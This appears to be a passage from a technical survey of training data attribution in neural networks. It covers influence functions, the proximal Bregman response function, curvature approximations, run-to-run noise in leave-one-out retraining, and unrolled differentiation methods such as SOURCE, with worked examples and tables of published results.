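The influence formula follows by approximation. Close to $\theta^s$, the average divergence is about $\frac12\Delta^\top G\Delta$, and the loss on the removed example changes by about $\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^\top\Delta$. Setting the gradient of the resulting objective to zero gives

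$$\Delta=\frac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

which is the damped influence estimate with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

Influence in this sense depends on the model's training predictions as well as its parameters, although Li and colleagues describe it as purely about parameters. Each training prediction that a parameter change disturbs adds a penalty, however short the change is, while a long change that leaves those predictions alone incurs only the distance penalty. The prediction penalties cover only the training inputs. For a language model, these predictions are the probabilities of the next word in the training text, which are quite different from the answers the model would write for a user.

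### The steps in a model stopped early

The averaging model with training values 1, 2 and 6 illustrates all the steps if its training stops at $\theta=2$ instead of the mean, 3. The table shows the removal of the value 6, with damping of 0.5 and the inverse approximated by the first two terms of a series with step size 0.5.

| Procedure | θ | Distance from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | 1.50 | – |
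| Warm-start retraining | 1.50 | 0 |
| Damped retraining | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| PBRF | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Linearised PBRF | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Influence estimate | 1.17 | 0.06 |

There is no warm-start gap because the loss has a single minimum. Non-convergence has the largest effect. From $\theta=2$, further training would reach 3 with all the values and 1.5 without the 6, so removing the 6 lowers $\theta$ by 1.5. But the retrained model's $\theta$ is only 0.5 below the stopped model's, because the extra training alone would raise it by 1. Under the PBRF, $\theta$ falls by 1.14, which is closer to the effect of the removal.

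The five distances add up to 1.38, but the cold-start result and the influence estimate differ by only 0.33 because some steps raise $\theta$ and others lower it. The sum of the distances is therefore an upper limit on the overall disagreement, and a large distance need not contribute much to it.

### Measuring the gaps

Bae and colleagues applied the decomposition to logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons, an autoencoder, four convolutional networks and a two-layer Transformer language model. They trained each model on its full dataset, then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time. The cold-start runs lasted one and a half times as long as the original training and used the same batch order for the original portion. The other runs lasted half as long as the original training. They computed the influence estimates using the Gauss-Newton matrix and thousands of steps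 of LiSSA, the series method.

They measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data, because they were mainly interested in the effect on predictions.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
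| Multilayer perceptron, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Except in logistic regression, where every part is close to zero, the gaps are much larger than the errors. The cancellation in the averaging model could still matter. On the Concrete data, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps are nearly equal, so the cold-start model's outputs could lie anywhere from 0.001 to 0.163 away from the PBRF's. Bae and colleagues also optimised the PBRF at a tenth of the base learning rate, which may account for some of the non-convergence gap because a smaller learning rate reduces random movement during training.

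The table doesn't show how much a removal changes the outputs under the PBRF. A solver error of 0.002 is negligible if the removal changes them by 0.1, but not if it changes them by 0.001. The correlations between predicted and actual changes in test loss, which Bae and colleagues calculated for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, are more informative on this point.

| Network | Pearson, cold-start | Pearson, warm-start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, cold-start | Spearman, warm-start | Spearman, PBRF |
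|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence estimates clearly track the PBRF, though they rank LeNet's removals less well. They show no consistent relationship with retraining. If each correlation is computed from 20 removals, values between about −0.44 and 0.44 are compatible with no relationship. Five of the 20 correlations with retraining fall outside that range, and two of those are negative.

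The correlation of −0.55 is not good evidence that the estimates are inversely related to the retraining results. The matching rank correlation is 0.01, so a few extreme values may be responsible, and another table in the same paper lists −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment.

The removals were also chosen at random, whereas Koh and Liang removed the images with the largest scores and found a correlation of 0.86 with warm-start retraining. A typical MNIST image has little effect on any given test loss, so small differences between runs can hide that effect.

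### What makes each part larger or smaller

Bae and colleagues then varied the settings of a multilayer perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST. Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced every part of the disagreement. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth, although Basu and colleagues had reported worse estimates in deeper networks.

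Stronger damping makes the curvature matrix easier to invert and keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$, which reduces the solver and linearisation errors, but it increases the proximity gap. With very heavy damping, the influence estimate and the PBRF both approach the same tiny step, $\frac{1}{n\lambda}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, so they would agree almost perfectly even though both would be of little use for predicting the effect of retraining.

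Removing more of the data increased both the warm-start gap and the linearisation error. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how well influence estimates for groups match the PBRF. For each of three models, they removed 100 random groups of training examples and predicted the change in loss on 100 test examples. The standard estimates ranked the groups accurately but predicted the sizes of the changes less accurately.

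Part of the error arises because the formula still counts the removed group's curvature, a problem Koh and colleagues had identified in convex models. Choi and colleagues subtracted an approximation of that curvature and rescaled each group's estimate, which improved the $R^2$ in all three models. The median $R^2$ was then 0.965 for a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, and 0.891 for logistic regression on the dog and fish photographs with 30% removed. Splitting each group into two clusters of examples and scaling each cluster's contribution separately raised these figures to 0.975 and 0.945. *Rescaled Influence Functions* instead adds up corrected estimates of the effect of removing each example alone, which takes less computation. This sum cannot capture the interaction between duplicates, because each estimate assumes that the other copy stays in the data.

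### An accurate answer to a different question?

The evidence for small image networks supports one part of Bae and colleagues' conclusion, that influence estimates approximate the PBRF well. The evidence for language models is weaker. In the Transformer, the linearisation and solver errors together were 8.3, more than a quarter of the proximity gap, and Bae and colleagues give no test-loss correlations for that model.

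The correlation of 0.98 is also less surprising than it looks, because Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that its first-order approximation would be the influence estimate. The two must agree when the change in an image's weight is small enough, and removing one of 6,000 images is a very small change. The experiment therefore tests whether the change is small enough and the solver accurate enough, but not whether the PBRF is worth knowing.

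Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that the PBRF's objective is non-standard and tailored to be close to influence functions. They propose a more ordinary reference for when only the finished model is available. One copy of the model continues training on the full dataset, another continues without the example, and the difference between them is the example's effect. They describe this as measuring the finished model's sensitivity to an example, whereas retraining from scratch measures the example's contribution to the model.

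Bae and colleagues had tried a similar procedure, which they call two-stage retraining, on four datasets. Here the influence estimates used the Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

| Data | Pearson correlation with warm-start retraining | With two-stage retraining | With PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
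| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

In two-stage retraining, once the effect of extra training was subtracted, influence estimates predicted the remaining changes in test loss moderately well. This supports the proposed explanation better than the PBRF correlations do, because two-stage retraining uses only the ordinary training loss.

Wei and colleagues' results are less favourable. They continued training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), averaged the effect of each removal over 100 random orders of the data, and compared these averages with the attribution scores by cosine similarity. Plain gradient products matched best at first but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions stayed accurate for longer but never reached the gradient products' highest similarity. All the methods did considerably worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2.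 The very high agreement with the PBRF therefore depends partly on its special objective, and is a poor guide to how well the scores predict the effects of ordinary further training.

### Which uses need retraining

Finding mislabelled examples doesn't require an exact retraining result. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a small MNIST training set, then ranked the images by how much removing each would change the loss on that same image. Checking the top 20% by PBRF score found over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence scores were similarly effective. Checking a random 20% of the images would find about 20% of the mislabelled ones. They did not compare this with checking the images that had the highest loss, which would take less computation and might work as well.

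The PBRF is also a reasonable target for someone studying a published model whose training procedure is unknown. It describes how the existing model would change if it were adjusted to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. This can help the person choose which training examples to inspect.

Other questions concern a model that never saw the data, such as whether a language model could still quote a book if the developer had left it out of the training data, or whether it would still refuse certain requests if it had not been trained on a particular set of conversations. A match to the PBRF is no evidence about either, as the model with two weights shows. That model fits its second example perfectly, so the gradient of the example's loss is zero. Removing the example therefore leaves the parameters at $(1,1)$ under the influence estimate, the PBRF and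 warm-start retraining. A model trained from scratch without the example outputs 0 on the example's input, whereas the original model outputs 1.

The same problem can affect facts that a large network has memorised. The better the network fits an example, the smaller that example's gradient, so a local method may give the example a low score even if it was the network's only source for the fact. To find out how a model trained without the data would behave, it is safer to use influence scores only to choose candidates and then test them by retraining, much as Koh and Liang did in their attack on the image classifier.

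### Better solvers and curvature approximations

Bae and colleagues kept solver error small by running LiSSA for thousands of steps, which must be repeated for every test example. This takes too much compute to answer many questions about a large model, so researchers often use a factored approximation instead, either K-FAC or EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to language models.

K-FAC and EK-FAC both ignore curvature between layers. Within a layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so the layer's curvature matrix factors into two smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million in total. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that inverting the factors separately is enough to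 invert their product. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one in a second pass over the data.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how these shortcuts affect attribution accuracy. They trained networks small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly, using 1,617 images of digits. For each configuration they retrained about 5,000 models on random halves of the data, then scored each method by LDS, which compares the method's predictions with the results of retraining. The Hessian did about as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or slightly better. Keeping only the curvature within layers lowered the LDS, EK-FAC lowered it further, and K-FAC was worst.

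The size of an error did not determine how much it lowered the LDS. The table shows each step's contribution to the total curvature error and to the total fall in LDS for an eight-layer network.

| Approximation added | Curvature error, 10 epochs | Fall in LDS, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Fall in LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
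| No curvature between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the loss in influence accuracy to K-FAC's mistaken curvatures. In this network, those curvatures explain most of the error after 10 epochs, but not most of the loss in LDS at either stage. After 10 epochs, when the network was far from converged, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix brought the estimate closer to the PBRF but further from retraining. This complicates the case for the PBRF, whose first-order approximation uses that matrix.

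Wang and colleagues found large gains from a better solver. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and repeatedly corrects it using the actual Gauss-Newton matrix. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 1 but the EK-FAC approximation gives 2. For a gradient of 1, the starting answer is then 0.5 instead of 1. With a step size of 1, each correction halves the remaining error, giving 0.75, then 0.875. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

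In many of the settings tested, ASTRA's influence scores reached an LDS of around 0.5, and averaging the scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. ASTRA's largest gain over EK-FAC was for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the LDS of the averaged scores rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC probably did so badly there because it makes additional simplifications for convolutional layers.

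Other papers give mixed evidence on EK-FAC. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.997 to 0.9996 between EK-FAC and explicitly computed curvature in small tests. Even with a cosine that high, there can be errors in directions that contribute little to a vector's length. *Under the Influence* found that EK-FAC's second pass did not clearly improve attribution over K-FAC in GPT-2-type models. That comparison used compressed gradients and tested whether the scores found sentences with a chosen property, so it doesn't contradict the LDS results.

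Compressing the gradients can add another error. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives how many dimensions a random projection of the gradients needs to preserve the scores, with or without damping. Its guarantee is about agreement with the uncompressed formula. Kreer and colleagues' sampling method, which needs no matrix inversion, is as accurate as the best conventional influence functions.

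An LDS of 0.6 is good evidence that influence estimates are related to the effects of retraining, because LDS compares them with models trained on different data, without the PBRF's penalties. It is also an easier test than Bae and colleagues' cold-start retraining, because it removes half the data instead of one example and averages results over several random seeds. Some of the near-zero correlations with cold-start retraining may therefore reflect random variation between training runs as well as the gaps that Bae and colleagues identified.

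## Repeated training runs: data effects against random variation

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different networks, because the initial parameters and the batch order are random. A program generates both from a number called a seed, so changing the seed changes the resulting model. When a model retrained without an example has a different loss from the original, the missing example accounts for only part of the difference, often very little.

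### The error that no method can remove

Suppose someone trains one model with an example and another without it, using different seeds, and measures the change in test loss, $Y$. Repeating the comparison gives a different $Y$ each time. If $p$ is a prediction that doesn't depend on the seeds, its average squared error is

$$E[(Y-p)^2]=(E[Y]-p)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The first term is the reducible error, which a better method could bring to zero by predicting the example's average effect. The second term is the irreducible error, which comes from training randomness and is the same for every method.

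In an invented example, removing one training example raises a test loss by 0.002 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two independent runs then has a variance of $2\times0.05^2=0.005$. If a method predicts a rise of 0.0015, its reducible squared error is $(0.002-0.0015)^2=0.00000025$, and removing this error would lower its average squared error by only one part in 20,000. Correlation is also uninformative, because if the average effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.002, even perfect predictions of those effects would have a correlation of only about 0.03 with differences measured from one pair of runs per example.

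Averaging over runs reduces the noise slowly. With $n$ runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $0.05\sqrt{2/n}$. It takes about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it for the shift of 0.002 to equal two standard errors.

Pairing the runs can eliminate most of this training. Both runs in a pair use the same seed, so much of the random variation cancels in the difference between their losses. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 across pairs, the standard error is $0.01/\sqrt n$ and about 100 pairs suffice. Pairing doesn't bias the result, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. The saving is this large only because the paired losses in the example have a correlation of 0.98. Schioppa and colleagues found that small differences between runs can grow exponentially during training,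 and pairing loses its advantage when the paired runs diverge.

Even 100 pairs is a low estimate. If the true effect is two standard errors, the measured effect will exceed two standard errors only half the time, and raising that to 80% takes about twice as many pairs. The effect of one example is also roughly inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. With ten times as much data and the same noise, the shift would be 0.0002, and detecting it would take 100 times as many runs.

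An influence score computed from one trained model also varies with that model's seed, which adds to the error. Averaging scores over several models removes most of this variation. This is probably one reason averaging raised the LDS in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### How often noise hides a single example

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images of handwritten digits from three classes, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For each training image they removed, they trained ten models with the image and ten without it, varying either the initial parameters or the batch order. In most experiments they also counted the last five checkpoints of each run as separate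 models.

They then tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of an average change at least as large as the one observed if the image had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. For a two-layer convolutional network on the digits, the average p-value was 0.331 when the initial parameters varied and 0.025 when only the batch order did. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.692 and 0.487.

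Larger networks gave noisier results. The table shows average p-values when only the batch order varied. The CIFAR-10 column uses only the final checkpoint of each run.

| Network | Three digit classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | 0.025 | 0.623 |
| Three-layer convolutional | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA | 0.786 | 0.777 |

The transformer had slightly fewer trainable parameters than the three-layer network, so the number of parameters in training doesn't explain its higher p-values.

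These p-values are only a rough guide because the test has two flaws with opposite effects. It measures the spread over all pairings of a model trained with the image and a model trained without it, including pairings with different seeds, so it doesn't benefit from shared seeds and overstates the noise. It also treats the 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as independent measurements, which understates the noise. If no image had any effect, a valid test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so averages of 0.69 and 0.79 suggest that the test overstates the noise in those cases. The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than for counting how many images have a real effect.

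Nguyen and colleagues also found that a score can be much more stable than the effect it is meant to estimate. When the initial parameters varied, the cosine similarity between training and test gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.331 for retraining. In the setting they examine most closely, no attribution method's average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. But the retraining averages are noisy, with only ten runs per condition, so the lack of correlation doesn't establish that the scores are wrong.

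They advise relying on attribution only where the effect is large compared with the noise. Such cases were rare, but they appeared in most of the experiments. Retraining to find them would defeat the purpose of an estimate, but another method may take less computation. For most attribution methods, the standard deviation of the scores across models correlated well with the standard deviation of the retraining effects, so someone with a few models trained on the full dataset could treat disagreement among their scores as a warning that the effect is noisy.

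### Effects on the spread as well as the average

For Nguyen and colleagues, random variation is mainly a reason for caution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make it part of what attribution should predict. A dataset $D$ leads to a distribution of trained models and so to a distribution $P_D$ of the measured quantity. They define the distributional influence of an example $z$ as

$$\Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

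where $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the difference in means, the difference in variances or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $s_1,s_2$, the version they use equals $\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2}$.

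The choice between measuring the change in the mean and measuring the Wasserstein distance can change which example ranks first. Suppose the measured quantity has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the full data. Removing example A raises the mean to 1.2 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, while removing example B raises the mean to 1.05 and the standard deviation to 0.5. A has four times B's effect on the mean, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

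In a regression with a single input variable, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the 30th training point shifted the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other point. Removing the 31st point, which had the largest Wasserstein influence, shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

A change in spread across runs can change behaviour even when the mean stays the same. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero, and the score is normally distributed across runs with a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every run produces a model that refuses. If removing an example raises the standard deviation to 1 and leaves the mean unchanged, about 16% of runs produce a model that complies. A method that predicts only the average score would assign this example no influence.

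Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the new distribution without retraining. They train several models on the full data, shift each one by its own predicted parameter change, and compare the measured quantity before and after. On MNIST, they used influence functions in this way to find training images whose removal would reduce the variance with little change in the mean. Retraining without those images confirmed the prediction.

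Influence functions don't always predict variance well. In a broader test on small networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a random tenth of the data, 20 separate times, and trained 50 models on each remaining set. They report that every method except differentiation through the training run fell short at predicting changes in variance. The top tenths of the rankings by mean and by variance overlapped by only 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would give. Noise in the retraining results may explain some of this, because a standard deviation estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 10%, which could hide small changes.

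### Influence functions without convexity

Shifting each model separately avoids the assumption that the training loss has a single minimum. The justification is Mlodozeniec and colleagues' theorem that, flat directions aside, the derivative taken through every step of training approaches the influence function. If $r_t$ is that derivative after $t$ steps, for a reduction in an example's weight, then on average over batches, and up to a constant scale,

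$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ the Hessian of the training loss at that step. Once the parameters have settled in a local minimum, $r$ stops changing when $Hr=\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which is the equation that the influence function solves at that minimum. Other runs may settle in other minima, and each has its own influence function.

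Their proof assumes conditions on training instead of convexity. The learning rate must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity, and training must approach its minimum fast enough. If a run converges to a saddle point instead, they expect the derivative to grow without limit. On the concrete data, the correlation between the influence estimates and the derivative rose to about 0.9 late in training, and was higher with smaller learning rates.

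The theorem concerns tiny changes in a training example's weight. Removing the example completely could lead a run to a different minimum, and a derivative taken along the original run would not capture that. The theorem also requires long training, and many language models are not trained for long on any one example.

### Leave-one-out retraining with 2,550 language models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken, and that we should expect low correlations with single runs. As evidence, they cite the correlation that approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds without pairing. But they made the predictions in that experiment by differentiating through each training run, not by using influence functions, and they tested only a small network trained on the concrete data.

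The *LoRIF* paper tests influence functions on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text. LoRIF is a compressed form of influence function that stores each training gradient as a product of thin matrices. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the passages and 50 more, each on all but one randomly chosen passage, for a total of 2,550 runs.

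All 51 models with the same seed shared their initial parameters and batch order. The omitted passage was not replaced, so its batch shrank from eight passages to seven and later batches stayed the same. The researchers switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and required the hardware to give repeatable results.

The measured effects and the influence scores were each averaged over the 50 seeds, and their rankings of the 50 omitted passages were then compared for each of 487 test passages. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGra (0.353 to 0.377). These intervals reflect the choice of test passages but not the choice of omitted passages or seeds, so they understate the total uncertainty.

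A correlation of 0.4 is good evidence that influence scores contain information about the effects of removing single examples, which the near-zero correlations in some early leave-one-out studies had put in doubt. It is harder to tell how accurate the scores are, because the paper doesn't estimate how much noise remains after averaging over 50 seeds. One could estimate this noise by splitting the seeds in half and correlating the effects measured in each half. If that correlation were 0.5, perfect predictions would have a correlation of about 0.82 with the measured effects, and the influence scores would be much worse than that. If it were 0.1, the limit would be about 0.43, and the scores would be nearly perfect.

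The experiment was also easier than a realistic one because each passage made up about 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than a document has in the training data of a modern language model.

Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal. Another experiment in the same paper removed the 128 highest-scoring passages for a test passage from a training set of 232,585. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose by 0.87 when LoRIF selected the passages. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring passages lowered it by 0.07. Both figures are averages over three seeds and ten test passages. Both experiments measured loss, not the models' generated text.

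### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues, who use a covariance in place of the inverse Hessian, also replace the single trained model with a distribution. Theirs covers parameter settings near one trained model instead of separate training runs. In the basic version, each training example $i$ has a weight $\beta_i$, and the probability of a parameter setting $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i\beta_iL(z_i,\theta))$, so settings with a low training loss are more likely. The average of a measured quantity $m$ is then

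$$E[m]=\frac{\int m(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i\beta_iL(z_i,\theta)}\,d\theta}{\int e^{-\sum_i\beta_iL(z_i,\theta)}\,d\theta}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\beta_i$ brings down a factor of $-L(z_i,\theta)$ in both integrals, which gives

$$\frac{dE[m]}{d\beta_i}=-E[m\,L(z_i,\theta)]+E[m]\,E[L(z_i,\theta)]=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(m,L(z_i,\theta)\big).$$

The Bayesian influence function uses the covariance between a test loss and the loss on a training example across parameter settings. If the two losses tend to be high at the same settings, the covariance is positive, so giving that example more weight should lower the test loss.

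In the averaging model with training values 1, 2 and 6, this distribution is normal with mean 3 and variance $\frac13$. The covariance between $\theta$ and the loss on the value 6 is $-1$, so the method predicts that removing the 6 will lower $\theta$ by 1, as the influence function does. For the loss on the test value 4, the method predicts a rise of 1.056, compared with the influence function's 1, because it partly accounts for the curvature of the losses. The true rise in the average test loss is 2.71, so the method, like the influence function, can be inaccurate when an example is a large share of the data.

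Kreer and colleagues draw samples for a neural network by repeatedly taking a small gradient step, adding random noise and pulling the parameters back towards their trained values. They record the losses as they go. The score's definition includes the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, so changing either one changes what the score measures.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining on random subsets of the data. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, it performed about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. The results varied considerably when they repeated the whole experiment with new seeds. They suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Training noise is another plausible explanation, since each repetition used only 100 retrained models, apparently one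 per subset. By comparison, the LDS experiments in *LoRIF* averaged five models per subset.

The method did worse on a language model. For Pythia-14M, a small model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, its LDS was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a comparison of gradients that ignores curvature. Its main advantage may be speed on larger models. For the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it scored a small set of passages about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, although Kreer and colleagues did not check those scores by retraining. Their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference list a model size of about three billion parameters and the unclear choice of settings among the method's limitations.

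Sampling around one model doesn't measure training randomness, because two runs with different seeds may end far apart, while the samples all stay close to one set of parameters. The Bayesian influence function also predicts only a change in an average, so it would miss a training example that affects only the spread.

### Averages and a single deployed model

An average over runs is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to include some data in the next training run. The developer doesn't yet know which model the run will produce, so they can predict only the average effect and the spread around it.

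A deployed model is the result of one run, so questions about it are different. Suppose its loss on some question is 0.06 lower than the average loss of models trained without a certain document, and that including the document lowers the loss by 0.002 on average. The other 0.058 is the difference between this model and the average model trained on the same data, so it would be wrong to credit it to the document. Nguyen and colleagues note that even if one treats the deployed model as fixed, the model trained without the document is still uncertain.

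The average can also hide effects that differ between runs. If removing an example raises the loss by 0.1 in half of all runs and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the removal changes the loss in every run.

The same limit applies to behaviour. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a model that refuses a certain request, and 80% do when a particular set of training examples is removed. These percentages don't determine how many individual runs would change. Between 10% and 20% of runs would switch from refusing to complying, and up to 10% would switch the other way. If a deployed model refuses, the probability that it would have complied without those examples is therefore between 11% and 22%.

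Paired runs could narrow this range, but the answer would depend on how one pairs them. *LoRIF* left a gap where the omitted passage had been. Moving every later passage forward to fill the gap would change all the later batches and might produce a different model. What a particular model would have been like without an example therefore depends on which parts of its training one holds fixed. Some methods that attribute a single run hold its seed fixed.

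## Differentiating through the whole training run

With the seed fixed, training is a deterministic calculation that turns example weights into parameters. Unrolled differentiation takes the derivative of this calculation, update by update, to find how a small change in one example's weight affects the finished model. It follows the path that training took to the final parameters, whereas an influence function starts from those parameters and treats them as a minimum of the training loss.

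### One weight, followed through every update

Let $w$ be the weight of example $z$, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if training leaves the example out. In plain gradient descent with batches of $B$ examples, step $k$ gives

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}w_i\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Write $u_k$ for $d\theta_k/dw$, the sensitivity of the parameters at step $k$ to the weight of $z$. Differentiating the update gives the recursion from Mlodozeniec and colleagues' theorem, with the opposite sign and for the actual batches of one run:

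$$u_{k+1}=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,u_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,c_k\nabla L(z,\theta_k),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss and $c_k$ is the number of times $z$ appears in the batch. The recursion starts from $u_0=0$. Its first term carries forward the difference that $z$ has already made, and its second adds a new push whenever training uses $z$ again. After $T$ steps, the predicted effect of removal on a measured quantity $m$ is $-\nabla m(\theta_T)^\top u_T$.

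This derivation never sets a gradient to zero or inverts a Hessian. If training stops early, so does the recursion. If the loss has many minima, the derivative describes the parameters this run reached.

Suppose we train the averaging model on the values 1, 2 and 6, once each and in that order, starting from $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Value used | θ before | θ after | Move at this step | Share left at the end | Effect on final θ |
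|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 3.625 | 2.375 | 1 | 2.375 |

Each step halves the effect of the earlier ones. The prediction for removing any one value is exact here. Without the 6, $\theta$ ends at 1.25, which is 2.375 lower. With the values in the opposite order, $\theta$ ends at 1.75, and removing the 6 lowers it by only 0.75. The influence formula does not include the order of the values. Applied to the final parameters, it predicts a fall of 0.79 in the first run and 1.42 in the second.

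An exact derivative doesn't remove the chain-rule error, which comes from treating the curved test loss as a straight line.

Following $u_k$ forwards requires a separate calculation for each training example. The same chain rule also works backwards, starting with $a_T=\nabla m(\theta_T)$ and computing $a_k=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,a_{k+1}$ for each earlier step. The contribution of using $z$ at step $k$ is then $-\frac{\eta_k}{B}c_k\,a_{k+1}^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$, so a single backward pass scores every training example for one measured quantity. However, the pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order.

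Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, retraced training in this way to find examples worth deleting from MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, their 300,000-parameter model was the largest to which anyone had applied the exact calculation by 2024. For larger models, Hara and colleagues considered unrolling only the last pass through the data.

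### SOURCE: a few checkpoints in place of the whole run

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In a direction of curvature $\sigma$, a later segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the effect of earlier data by about $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. With $\eta K=10$, about 90% of the effect remains where the curvature is 0.01, and almost none remains where it is 1.

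The experiments used six checkpoints per run, so SOURCE took about six times as much compute as an influence function with the same EK-FAC curvature. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions in most tests. It had a clear advantage when training stopped after three passes through the data, and when a model trained on one dataset and then on another. All methods were much less accurate when retraining left out only one example, because noise between runs matters most in that case.

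### MAGIC: the exact derivative for one run

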